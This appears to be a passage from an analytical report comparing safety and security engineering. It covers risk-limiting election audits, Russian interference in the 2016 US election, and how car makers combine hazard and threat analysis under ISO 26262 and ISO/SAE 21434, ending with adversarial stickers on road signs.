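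But 600 is an average, and officials who draw exactly 600 ballots have only a little better than an even chance of finishing. Ottoboni and colleagues suggest multiplying by two to four for a chance of about 90 per cent. In Iowa in 2016, Donald Trump led by 10.1 per cent of the votes cast for him and Hillary Clinton. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020) report in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* that officials there would have needed a first sample of 1,520 ballots for a 90 per cent chance of finishing at a 10 per cent risk limit. The standard rule assumes that auditors update the score after each ballot, but real auditors fetch a large batch before they calculate anything. A rule designed for batches reduced the first sample to 753 ballots.

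The number of ballots an audit must check hardly depends on the size of the electorate. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008 could have confirmed Barack Obama's win there at a 10 per cent risk limit. Close elections require much larger samples. At a one-point margin and a 5 per cent risk limit, the formula gives about 60,000 ballots.

Officials can save work with a comparison audit, in which they check each sampled paper ballot against the machine's own record of that ballot. Each ballot carries more information than in a polling audit, because a ballot for Bob that the machine recorded for Alice reveals an error. With a five-point margin, a 10 per cent risk limit and a valid vote on every ballot, a comparison audit that finds no discrepancies can stop after 96 ballots, while a polling audit needs about 1,840 on average. But the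 voting system must export its reading of every ballot, and in 2012 no federally certified system did. Many officials still prefer comparison because polling takes so much work at margins below 1 per cent, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026).

Probabilities are usually a weak defence against attackers, but they work in these audits because the auditors choose the ballots at random. Colorado, which began routine statewide audits in 2017, selects its sample with a random number generator, whose starting value officials set by rolling ten-sided dice twenty times in public. An attacker may understand the statistics and still not know which ballots the auditors will examine. Ottoboni and colleagues point out that officials have to fix the order of the ballots before they roll the dice, or an insider could rearrange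 them to suit the sample.

Lindeman and Stark say an audit may be "mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody added, removed or altered paper ballots. They prefer ballots that voters mark themselves to slips that a machine prints, because many voters may not read the slip. Rivest also identified a limit of software independence. A touch-screen might win a candidate a few votes by displaying her name in slightly brighter characters. His definition doesn't cover that, because no correct outcome exists until the voter has chosen.

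### The attacks of 2016

Most of the public record on interference in the 2016 election comes from two investigations. Special counsel Robert Mueller submitted his report to the U.S. Department of Justice in 2019, and the Senate Intelligence Committee began publishing its findings, in several volumes, that same year.

In his U.S. Department of Justice report, Mueller found that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had broken into the email accounts of people working for Hillary Clinton's campaign and into the networks of Democratic Party organisations. They released stolen documents through a website called DCLeaks and an invented hacker, Guccifer 2.0, and also transferred material to WikiLeaks. The break-ins were breaches of confidentiality, a problem familiar to any security team. The publicity that followed worked partly because journalists considered the emails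 newsworthy.

The GRU also probed state election systems. The first volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) describes how officials in Illinois noticed in July 2016 that an unusual amount of data was leaving a voter registration website. Intruders had entered commands in a field meant for ordinary text, and the site's database had run them. The FBI circulated the internet addresses used in the attack, and investigators then found contact between those addresses and networks in another 20 states. By late August, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, had concluded that the Russians had targeted all 50 states, and later intelligence supported his conclusion.

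Most of the activity was scanning. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) official compared it to walking down a street to see who is home, trying a few doorknobs and getting through a small number of doors. The committee found no evidence that anybody had changed a vote or a registration record. It admitted that its view was limited because it did not know how thoroughly local officials had examined their databases.

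According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, however, the intruders could have altered or deleted registration data in a few states, though apparently not votes. Deletions could have led to long queues and to legitimate voters being turned away. A risk-limiting audit would not have detected this, because it examines only the ballots that were cast. Rivest had identified the same weakness in poll books, and a clerk could have caused the same harm by deleting the wrong file.

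The remaining operation was a social media campaign, which required no intrusion. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran it to inflame political and social conflict in the United States, with money from the businessman Yevgeniy Prigozhin, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Its staff posed as Americans. LSU's *Russia and The Mueller Report* lists about 3,500 Facebook advertisements costing $100,000 in total, and a group called United Muslims of America with more than 300,000 followers. According to DFRLab's *Mueller Report Roundup* (2019), Facebook estimated that the agency's accounts had reached up to 126 million people, and Twitter told 1.4 million users that they might have been in contact with one. "Reached" means that a post may have appeared on a person's screen, even if they scrolled past it.

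### A job that nobody had

Checkoway and colleagues traced the flaws in cars to the places where one company's code met another's. The Senate committee gave a similar explanation for 2016, writing that Russia had exploited "seams" between federal powers and the protection of the states. American intelligence agencies focus on foreign targets and have little authority over domestic computers. State officials run elections but had no experience defending them against a foreign military service. DHS and the FBI sent alerts containing the suspicious addresses, but these often went to the wrong people, and they gave no clear reason to take this threat more seriously than the many others in a technician's inbox.

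On 6 January 2017 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Jeh Johnson, designated election systems as critical infrastructure, a category that already included power grids and dams. The designation gave states priority for federal help if they asked for it, but did not put Washington in charge of elections. In 2018 Congress added $380 million for the states to improve their cybersecurity and replace vulnerable machines. The committee thought DHS's work had probably been effective, especially in states that used its security assessments. (The federal government began to cut back this help in 2025.)

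Johnson's definition of election infrastructure covered polling places, storage facilities, voting machines, registration databases and the systems that report results. It therefore included the state systems that had been probed, but not social media companies or the parties and campaigns whose emails the GRU had stolen. DHS likewise left out attacks on parties when it counted the states that Russia had targeted.

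That left Facebook to deal with the Internet Research Agency's accounts, but no department there was clearly responsible for them. The security team, under Alex Stamos, pursued people who stole accounts or spread malicious software. The agency's staff had mostly opened accounts and bought advertisements, as any customer could. Facebook's moderators judged posts one at a time against rules on subjects such as violence and nudity. A post about immigration or police shootings might break none of those rules, even if the agency had written it.

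In April 2017, Jen Weedon, William Nuland and Stamos wrote in *Information Operations and Facebook* that the company had to expand its security work beyond hacked accounts, spam and fraud to include attempts to manipulate political discussion. An *information operation* is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. The paper described how operators collect information on their targets, sometimes by hacking them, then produce content and use coordinated fake accounts to make it look popular. Facebook would look mainly for fake accounts and coordination, which it could detect without deciding whether a post was true.

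The paper named no country. It estimated that the operations Facebook knew about had less than a tenth of one per cent of the reach of all civic content. In September 2017 Stamos announced that Facebook had since found about 470 accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, that had bought some 3,000 advertisements. Most of the advertisements did not mention the election or a candidate. The estimate of 126 million people followed at the end of October. A competent team that had defined the problem well still seems to have missed much of the most important example, which suggests that an operation is hard to find when it uses a service more or less as its designers intended.

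Stamos made a more general version of this point at the Black Hat security conference in July 2017, saying that security researchers paid too much attention to technically impressive flaws and too little to abuse, in which people use a product correctly to cause harm. By the usual definitions, such abuse belongs to neither security nor safety. A security engineer may see nothing to repair because the system has not been compromised, and a safety engineer looking for accidents may overlook it because the harm is deliberate. When Stamos left Facebook in August 2018, the company appointed no successor and said it had moved its security specialists into its product and engineering teams.

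### Propaganda as a cybersecurity problem

In July 2018 Jonathon Morgan and Renée DiResta, who both worked for a company that tracked online disinformation, argued in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that governments and companies should treat information operations as attacks on a system. They thought that modern operations depended less on any particular claim than on how networks spread it, while analysts had concentrated on who was behind a piece of propaganda and whether its claims were true. Operators place material where there is already a large audience, aim it at receptive people and manipulate ranking algorithms so that more people see it. Each account that passes the material on appears to be working normally, just as a computer may relay malware without any visible fault.

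Refuting stories one by one is slow and usually comes too late. No single organisation has enough information, either. Facebook and Twitter have detailed data about their own users, outside researchers can watch a story move between platforms, and governments know what foreign states are planning. Morgan and DiResta proposed an information sharing and analysis centre, like those banks and airlines already used to warn each other about attacks. They also wanted platforms to let outsiders test new features for weaknesses before launch, and to quarantine parts of a network that were spreading an operation.

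The proposals for sharing and testing are sensible whether or not one accepts the theory. The evidence they offered for urgency is weaker than it looks. They cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of Twitter in which false stories were 70 per cent more likely than true ones to be retweeted. But the study covered stories that fact-checkers had investigated, whatever their origin, and it attributed the difference mainly to human users rather than automated accounts. The finding reflects what people like to share, and is little evidence of how much a hostile government can add to the spread of false stories.

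A group that included DiResta tried to turn the argument into a working tool. In the Credibility Coalition's *Building standards for misinfosec* (2019), volunteers from information security and other fields presented AMITT (Adversarial Misinformation and Influence Tactics and Techniques), which its maintainers later combined with a similar framework and renamed DISARM. The volunteers had collected more than 63 incidents and modelled AMITT on ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of computer intruders' methods. They distinguished a campaign, such as Russia's whole effort in 2016, from an incident, a shorter attack that may be part of a campaign.

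AMITT has four phases, which its first version divided into twelve stages. The Internet Research Agency's attempt to keep Black Americans from voting in 2016 can serve as an example. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the analysis company Graphika described the attempt in a report to the Senate committee, and CyberScoop's *Russian disinformation ops were bigger than we thought* summarises their findings.

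| Phase | Stages | The attempt to keep Black voters at home |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Strategy; objectives | The agency aimed to deepen social divisions and sent staff to the United States in 2014 to gather information. |
| Preparation | Inventing people; building networks; choosing targets; making content; choosing channels | Staff posed as Black activists, built up followings on several platforms and aimed advertisements at Black users. |
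| Execution | Preparing the audience; exposing it to the message; moving to offline events; keeping the operation going | Accounts urged Black voters to boycott the election, or gave them incorrect voting procedures. |
| Evaluation | Measuring the effect | The agency tracked audience sizes and reactions, according to a US indictment of 2018. |

The table shows why a defender might find AMITT useful. The working group borrowed the military phrase "left of boom", meaning before the explosion, for everything that happens before a campaign affects people's beliefs or behaviour. By the time a false voting instruction circulates, officials can only publish the correct one and hope it reaches the same people. The fake activists had existed for much longer, and a platform that removed them early would not have had to rebut their later posts.

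However, the stages would also fit a charity's vaccination drive or an advertising campaign for shoes, and the working group studied marketing frameworks before it settled on one from information security. An intruder's methods, such as typing commands into a voter registration form, are suspicious in themselves, whereas most methods of persuasion are innocent unless somebody lies about who is speaking. AMITT helps people describe an operation in common terms once they have found it. In 2019 the group still listed testing and refining the framework among its next steps, so there was no evidence yet that it stopped any operations.

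### Where the comparison fails

Rivest could define a faulty vote count because the marks on the paper determine the correct result before anybody checks it. There is no such standard for beliefs. An engineer can compare a lift controller with its specification, but nobody has a specification for what a voter should think about immigration, and most people would find the idea alarming.

Defenders can sometimes avoid this objection. Facebook's rules required people to use their real identities, so a Russian employee who posed as an activist in Atlanta broke the rules whether or not the posts were accurate. Posts that give incorrect voting procedures are also easy to judge, because the law sets the date and method of voting. But the objection applies fully to the leaked emails, which were largely genuine. It also applies to the many real Americans who repeated the agency's posts because they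 agreed with them.

Quarantine is difficult when people share false stories sincerely. The owner of an infected computer wants the infection removed, but a person who has shared a political story usually sees nothing wrong with it and may reasonably call its removal censorship. The AMITT working group decided that the intentions of people who spread false information in an attack made no difference to the harm. That is a fair assumption for an analyst tracing how a story spread, but as a rule for deciding what to delete, it would treat sincere citizens as part of a foreign attack.

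Morgan and DiResta knew that platforms were accused of censorship, and they blamed this partly on late detection, which forces companies to act after a story has become popular. Earlier action might attract less attention, but it would rest on less evidence, and mistakes would be harder for outsiders to notice. In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from ordering most removals of this kind, so private companies would make the decisions, perhaps on advice from intelligence agencies. Leverett and colleagues had already warned about such agencies' influence on safety policy.

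It is also doubtful how much harm the agency's posts did. In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017* (2020), Christopher Bail and colleagues followed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats for about a month and found no evidence that interacting with the agency's accounts substantially changed any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The users who interacted most with the accounts tended to hold strong political views already, so there was less room to change their views.

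In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior* (2023), Gregory Eady and colleagues linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian posts, and strong Republicans saw the most. Users saw far more posts from ordinary news organisations and politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

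These results give good reason to doubt that the posts decided the election, but they don't rule out every effect. Both studies cover Twitter, while the agency had much larger audiences on Facebook and Instagram. Neither measures the effect of the leaked emails, which the ordinary press covered heavily. A sample of 1,500 also cannot detect a shift of a few votes in a thousand, and margins in a few decisive states in 2016 were below 1 per cent.

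Regulators also acted against car hacking without a single known injury, but they could point to a mechanism: researchers had shown that one command could make two distant cars respond in the same way. Nobody has shown that one message can make a million voters respond in the same way, so the worst-case argument is weaker for propaganda than for car hacking. Defending against propaganda also probably has greater drawbacks, including mistakes about legitimate speech.

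In 2016, American officials disagreed about whether to tell the public what Russia was doing, because some feared that a warning would convince people that the voting systems were insecure. The Senate committee thought Russia might have wanted its probing discovered for this reason. Officials who have kept the paper ballots can answer doubts about the vote count by checking a sample of a few hundred in front of witnesses. But if a losing candidate claims that foreign propaganda changed the result, no comparable test can confirm or refute the claim.

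## How the car industry analyses accidents and attacks together, 2016 to 2026

Car makers have kept separate procedures for accidents and attacks since the Jeep recall of 2015, and engineers are still working out how to connect them. The car makers could have adopted a single procedure, because everybody agrees that a car should not swerve into oncoming traffic, whatever makes it swerve, whereas nobody has a specification for what voters should believe.

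### Four documents for one car

The older procedure comes from ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It covers *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on electronics and software working correctly or failing harmlessly. Mechanical failures such as a snapped steering column are outside its scope, so *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, a study by Becker, Brewer and colleagues for the US regulator NHTSA, excludes them.

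A car can also cause harm while every part works as designed, for instance when low sun hides a lane marking from its camera. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

Attacks have a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO and the engineering association SAE International published in 2021. It replaced J3061, a 2016 SAE guidebook. According to *Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), J3061 distinguished accidental faults from purposeful attacks but treated every safety-critical system as cybersecurity-critical too. The reverse doesn't hold, because a system that only stores the owner's contacts may need protection from thieves but can't injure anybody. J3061 departed from the 1992 definitions of Burns, McDermid and Dobson, under which a system could not be both safety-critical and security-critical.

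In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, an authority must approve both the manufacturer's way of managing cybersecurity and each type of vehicle before the vehicles can be sold. According to Green's *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, the regulation has been mandatory for new vehicles in dozens of markets since July 2024. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, does not apply it. A companion, Regulation 156, covers software updates. The table uses invented steering problems as examples and gives the editions that Czekster's *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) lists as the latest.

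| Document | Subject | Edition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | 2011, revised 2018 | A sensor reports the driver's effort in the wrong direction. |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a malfunction | 2022 | Lane-keeping software follows an old road marking. |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | 2021 | Somebody sends forged commands to the steering motor. |
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of manufacturers and vehicle types | 2021 | An authority asks how the maker guards against forged commands. |

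This division leaves a gap. *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* (Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, 2018) warned that a product could pass its safety certification and still be open to an attack that causes an accident. Safety standards still generally left out deliberate abuse, and a new version usually took about ten years. The edition of ISO 26262 that the paper reviewed did not mention security, but the 2018 edition requires companies to keep their safety and cybersecurity staff in communication.

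### A steering fault as an accident

In electric power steering, a sensor measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, and a computer sets how much force a motor adds. In some cars the computer can also turn the rear wheels, or steer without the driver, for example to correct for a crosswind.

ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Becker and colleagues listed everything the steering system does and asked how each function could go wrong. If the sensor misreports which way the driver is turning the wheel, the motor may steer the car the wrong way. They found four hazards for the vehicle as a whole: too much sideways movement, too little, a sudden loss of power assistance, and drag from badly positioned rear wheels.

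Drivers have experienced the third of these on the road. In early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars because their power steering could fail, making them harder to steer, especially at low speed. Quartz (2026) reports that the fault involved irregular voltages and stressed components on a circuit board. Tesla dealt with it through a remote software update.

Analysts next rate each hazard in particular driving situations. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest for the driver to prevent harm. The steering manufacturer JTEKT, in *Development of ECU Hardware for EPS Conforming to Functional Safety (ISO26262)* (2016), rates an error in the motor's output C3 because the error interferes greatly with driving. Becker and colleagues also consider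 attention, distinguishing drivers who are following what an automated steering system does from those who have stopped watching and can't safely take over at once.

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The standard sets out the levels in a table, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reproduces the table by adding the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. A sudden swerve on a motorway might score S3, E4 and C3, and receive ASIL D.

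The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the system. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) gives a failure probability for ASIL D of one in 100 million per hour, or roughly one failure in 11,400 years of continuous driving. Engineers also write a safety goal for each hazard and turn the goals into detailed requirements. The full steering study, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* (Becker, Nasser and colleagues, 2018), has four safety goals and 125 requirements and is 454 pages long.

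### The same fault as an attack

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) explains the steps with a headlamp example from a draft of the standard. The same steps work for steering.

Analysts first identify something worth protecting, such as the messages on the car's internal network that tell the steering motor how much force to apply. The relevant property is integrity, because a false message could make the car swerve. Analysts call the swerve the damage scenario and an attacker forging the message the threat scenario.

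They then rate the damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible, separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. The safety rating comes from ISO 26262, so a fatal swerve is severe. In the headlamp example, losing the lights while driving at night is major for safety and negligible for privacy.

Next they look for an attack path. In the headlamp example, the attacker breaks into the navigation computer through its cellular connection and sends a false command, which a gateway passes on to the lamp's part of the network. An attacker could reach the steering the same way if the gateway let steering commands through.

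Analysts rate the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low, according to the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it takes. Dantas and colleagues assume that an expert with ordinary equipment, public information and unlimited access needs 14 days to break into the navigation computer. They rate the feasibility of this attack as high, but warn that their figures are only samples. A quicker method mainly considers how far away the attacker can be. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) applies this method, again to a headlamp, and gives more remote attacks a higher feasibility rating.

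Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The headlamp attack has major impact and high feasibility, so it scores 4. An attack on the steering with severe impact and high feasibility would score 5. The company can then remove the source of the risk, reduce it, share it with a supplier or insurer, or accept it. For the headlamp, Dantas and colleagues recommend a firewall behind the gateway.

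### When a rare danger is not rare

A company would be wrong to save work by adding attacks to its existing HARA, listing a forged command as one more cause of a swerve and keeping the same integrity level. An invented example shows why.

Suppose the steering pulls suddenly to one side on a mountain road with a sheer drop and no barrier. The fall would probably kill the people in the car (S3), and the driver would have almost no time to react (C3). Most cars spend hardly any time on such roads, so the exposure is E1. The three numbers add up to 7, which gives ASIL A, the lowest level. But an attacker who can track the car, as Checkoway and colleagues could in 2011, can wait until it reaches the mountain road. The exposure should then be rated E4, which raises the same hazard to ASIL D, the highest level.

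| Exposure, with S3 and C3 | Sum | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | 7 | A |
| E2 (low) | 8 | B |
| E3 (medium) | 9 | C |
| E4 (high) | 10 | D |

The exposure rating makes sense for faults that occur regardless of where the car is. Their probability is then

$$P(\text{fault and situation}) = P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{situation})$$

and a rare situation makes the product small. For an attack, the second factor is the probability of the situation given that somebody is attacking:

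$$P(\text{attack and situation}) = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{situation} \mid \text{attack})$$

An attacker who waits for the right moment brings this second factor close to 1. The first factor remains unknown. Luca Arnaboldi, a security researcher at the University of Birmingham, tells Green that he can't calculate the probability that somebody will decide to put a rock on the road, but that once it is there, it affects the car the same way as in an accident.

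Safety engineers sometimes worry that hazard ratings are too high. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) reports that some hazards reached ASIL C mostly because cars are so often on highways and city streets. It argues that a cruise control fault at high speed in a city would be rare, given speed limits and corners, and warns that needlessly high levels raise the cost of testing. The objection is fair for accidents, but an attacker can choose to make the car accelerate in a city.

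Rating every attack as E4 would not solve the problem either. Many hazards would rise to ASIL D, and much of what ASIL D requires would do little against an attacker. For example, a motor that fails only once in 11,400 years would still respond to a forged command. Analysts can avoid the mistake in a TARA by taking only the severity rating from the HARA and leaving out exposure. When safety is at stake, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) also counts the driver's ability to limit the harm. That seems reasonable, although an attacker may be able to reduce this ability by suppressing a warning or turning up the radio.

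The arithmetic for accidents and attacks also differs when several routes lead to the same harm. Engineers draw these routes as fault trees for accidents and attack trees for attacks. If two independent faults each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a swerve, a fault tree gives the chance of at least one as 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01, or 19 per cent. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) explains that an attack tree keeps the larger of the two values, here 10 per cent. One interpretation is that the attacker will choose the best route. Abouelnaga and Jakobs likewise rate an attack by its most feasible route when there are alternatives, but by its least feasible step when every step is necessary. Anyone who puts faults and attacks into one tree has to decide which rule applies where they meet.

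### SAHARA and STPA-Sec

In 2015 Georg Macher and colleagues published SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis), which extends the HARA with a search for security threats. Analysts examine each component using a checklist called STRIDE, short for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the steering motor, spoofing could be a forged command, and denial of service could be a flood of messages that keeps real commands from arriving. The analysts estimate the skill and resources each attack would take and how serious it could be, and they pass any threat to life on to the HARA.

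In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) see a clear advantage in having safety and security staff work together using shared terms. But the meetings take a lot of time, and everyone attending has to be competent. Security specialists were still scarce, and often couldn't attend as many meetings as the safety engineers. The exposure problem can also return when analysts add a threat to the hazard analysis, unless they remember that attackers choose when to attack.

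*SaSeVAL* (2021) starts from a finished HARA instead. A tester takes a safety goal, such as keeping the steering from acting against the driver, and searches a library of threats for one that could violate it. The tester then describes an attack in enough detail for somebody to try it. The car passes if its defences preserve the safety goal. The paper is mainly about writing these descriptions, not carrying out the attacks.

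William Young and Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose reactor example Rushby used, had proposed a larger change in 2013. They argued that engineers should start with the losses they can't accept and prevent them whatever the cause, instead of listing possible attackers and responding to each. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to security. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) compares the method to reinforcing a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. Several threats, including some that nobody has thought of, may depend on the same weakness, so removing it can stop them all.

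The analysis has four steps. Engineers first list the losses and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command, what carries it out and what information comes back. Next they ask how each command could be dangerous, for instance if it came at the wrong time or failed to come at all. Finally they look for ways this could happen.

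Becker and colleagues, who used STPA as well as a more conventional method, give the example of a computer that turns the rear wheels opposite to the front wheels when neither the driver nor another system has commanded it. This movement helps a car turn at low speed, but could make it unstable at high speed. A faulty sensor or a forged message might cause the error. A single constraint could address both causes by forbidding the rear wheels to turn that way above a certain speed, whatever command arrives.

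This resembles Rivest's rule of verifying election results instead of voting machines. But voting software can't alter a paper ballot, whereas the program that enforces the constraint on the rear wheels probably runs on the car's own network. An attacker who can change that program, or falsify the speed it reads, can bypass the constraint. Engineers therefore still need a threat model to know which parts of the car an attacker could reach.

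STPA-Sec is also better suited to analysing dangerous movements than threats to confidentiality. Researchers who tried it on a real automotive case found that it gave little guidance on deliberate causes and did not cover confidentiality well. Yu and colleagues studied a system that lets drivers unlock a car with a smartphone. If a thief copies the digital key, the lock later responds correctly to a valid command, so an analysis of commands may miss the earlier theft. Yu and colleagues extended STPA-Sec to follow the data instead, and they found more problems with information this way than with the original method.

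### When the aims conflict

Even a good joint analysis may end with two requirements that a car can't fully satisfy at once. Kolb and colleagues' standard example is a door, which traps people in a fire if it is locked and lets in burglars if it isn't. When they wrote both requirements as logical rules, the rules were consistent only if a fire and a burglary never happened at the same time. Similarly, a car's doors should unlock after a crash so that rescuers can get in, but then a thief who can imitate the crash signal can also open them. Designers can require several sensors to agree before the doors unlock, but each extra condition makes the doors more likely to stay locked after a real crash.

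A car's small computers need processor time to encrypt a message or check its sender, and this can delay a command to the brakes. Ranjbar and colleagues describe a system called SEDAN that sets the strength of protection separately for each message. In experiments with data from a Chevrolet Camaro, it met every safety-critical deadline and still improved security. Careful design may therefore resolve most of this conflict between security and safety.

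Shutting a system down is harder to reconcile with security. If an electric power steering motor goes wrong, switching it off leaves the driver with heavy steering that still works. Steer-by-wire has no mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels in normal operation, so switching it off without a backup would leave the driver with no steering. An attacker who can imitate a fault can also use the shutdown to attack the car, as with Leveson's reactor.

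Ranjbar and colleagues report that INDRA, a program that detects attacks by learning a car's normal network traffic and looking for departures from it, caught more than 80 per cent of many kinds of attack, with false alarms in under 1 per cent of cases. Even that false-alarm rate might be too high if each alarm made the car stop, because stopping on a motorway is dangerous.

Johnson and Kelly point out that an attacker may be able to find a car's weaknesses by reading the argument its manufacturer needs to certify it as safe.

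Security engineers want to update a car's software quickly to fix a flaw, while safety engineers prefer to change as little as possible, since any change can introduce a fault. This conflict lasts as long as the car is in use. Dantas and colleagues cite the coordinator of a US defence research project, who said that changing one line of aviation software can cost millions of dollars. Johnson and Kelly observe that several major security patches may come out in less time than it takes to redo the analysis. A manufacturer may then have to choose between leaving a known flaw open and releasing software that nobody has fully re-examined.

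Dantas and colleagues propose automating the analysis and redoing only the parts that a change affects. When they added software updates to their headlamp system, their program found three new attack paths, through the diagnostic port, Bluetooth and the cellular connection, and suggested two places where a monitor could block them. The result is promising, but a headlamp is much simpler than a whole car, and people still had to supply the damage scenarios and the difficulty of each attack step.

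### What joint analysis has achieved

The best evidence for joint analysis is that it finds hazards that a safety analysis misses. Hänninen and colleagues studied vehicles that carry material through an underground mine and that operators can drive from the surface. They first analysed the hazards under a safety standard for machinery, then added people who might misuse or sabotage the system, and the connections those people could use. This "quite easily" revealed new hazards, which the first analysis had left out because their causes were not failures. The researchers don't say how many they found, or whether a separate security team would have found them too, so the study is stronger evidence for considering attacks than for combining the two analyses.

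The choice of method also affects what analysts find. Yu and colleagues cite a comparison of two joint methods, STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, applied to remote software updates for cars. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, while CHASSIS was better suited to following information from its creation to its deletion.

Kolb and colleagues reviewed 14 formal methods for analysing safety and security together. Half combined fault trees with attack trees. None introduced a new way to represent how safety and security affect each other, or a new measure of the trade-off between them. Only five could represent all four relationships covered by the review, in which one requirement depends on another, strengthens it, conflicts with it or has no effect on it. The researchers found no large case studies of the two together, although there were many of each separately. The biggest combined tree they list had 24 gates,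 the points where branches join.

Johnson and Kelly go further and doubt that a unified method is the right aim. They found no such method in wide use, which they blame on simplifications that fail in real projects. They propose that safety and security teams work separately but exchange specific information at agreed points. This suits companies where the teams are already separate, though somebody still has to decide which information the other team needs. Their paper describes the framework but does not show that it produces safer systems.

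*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports on an April 2024 seminar for experts from the car industry, aviation and research. The participants agreed that ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 lacked clear methods for including security risks in a safety assessment. Companies had therefore developed their own methods, with inconsistent results. None of these studies shows that joint analysis has reduced accidents or successful attacks, and a reduction would be hard to show because so few known attacks have injured anybody.

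### Cameras and altered signs

Software that learns from examples makes it even harder to separate accidents from attacks. Engineers can't list every condition in which a program trained on pictures of road signs will misread one. In Green's example, a speck of dust on the lens makes the program read a 30 mph sign as 70. No component has broken, so the error fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262.

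Someone can also cause such an error on purpose. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a recognition program read it as a speed limit sign. They succeeded in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames recorded from a moving vehicle. They tested a program they had trained themselves, not the complete system of a production car, which might have corrected the error using other sensors or information.

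The sticker is an attack, but the attacker needs no access to any car or its network. One sign could fool every passing car that uses the same program. Because somebody has to walk up to the sign, a feasibility rating based on distance could misleadingly rank the attack as less feasible than one over the internet.

In December 2024 ISO issued ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI component, systematic errors or random hardware faults. A misreading caused by dust on a lens fits the first category. One caused by a sticker on a road sign might fit too, if engineers think the program should have recognised the sign anyway, but the security standard still covers the act of placing the sticker.

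Recent findings give some reason to doubt what certification shows about such systems. Green reports Arnaboldi's view that current frameworks mostly consider individual component failures that engineers have defined in advance. A system may meet them and still behave unpredictably on the road. Green also cites results from the hacking competition Pwn2Own. In 2024, contestants took over a Tesla control computer in under 30 seconds, not counting the time needed to develop the attack. In 2025, researchers revealed 49 previously unknown flaws in automotive systems over three days. Green doesn't say which certificates the products held, so the results show that flaws are common but not how much certification helps.

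According to the same article, attacks on automotive and mobility organisations more than doubled in 2025, and 92 per cent were remote. These figures cover attacks on organisations, so they may include thefts of customer data and other attacks that never endangered a driver.

Ranjbar and colleagues explain that more testing may not be enough, because the programs learn from data with few examples of rare dangerous situations, and engineers often can't tell why a program made a particular decision. The experts at the 2024 seminar thought that, because of these limits, learned components should not yet be used in functions where a failure would be unacceptable. They also discussed surrounding such components with conventional software that checks their output, though this gives up some of the benefit of learning.

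A map could provide one such check. If the camera reads 70 on a road the map lists as 30, the car can stay at 30, whether dust or a sticker caused the error. But the experts had no settled rule for when a learned component and its monitor disagree. The map may be out of date, for example, if a town has just lowered the limit outside a school. A car could always obey the lower limit, but then anyone with a counterfeit sign could slow motorway traffic to 30.

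## Election security after generative AI, 2020 to 2026

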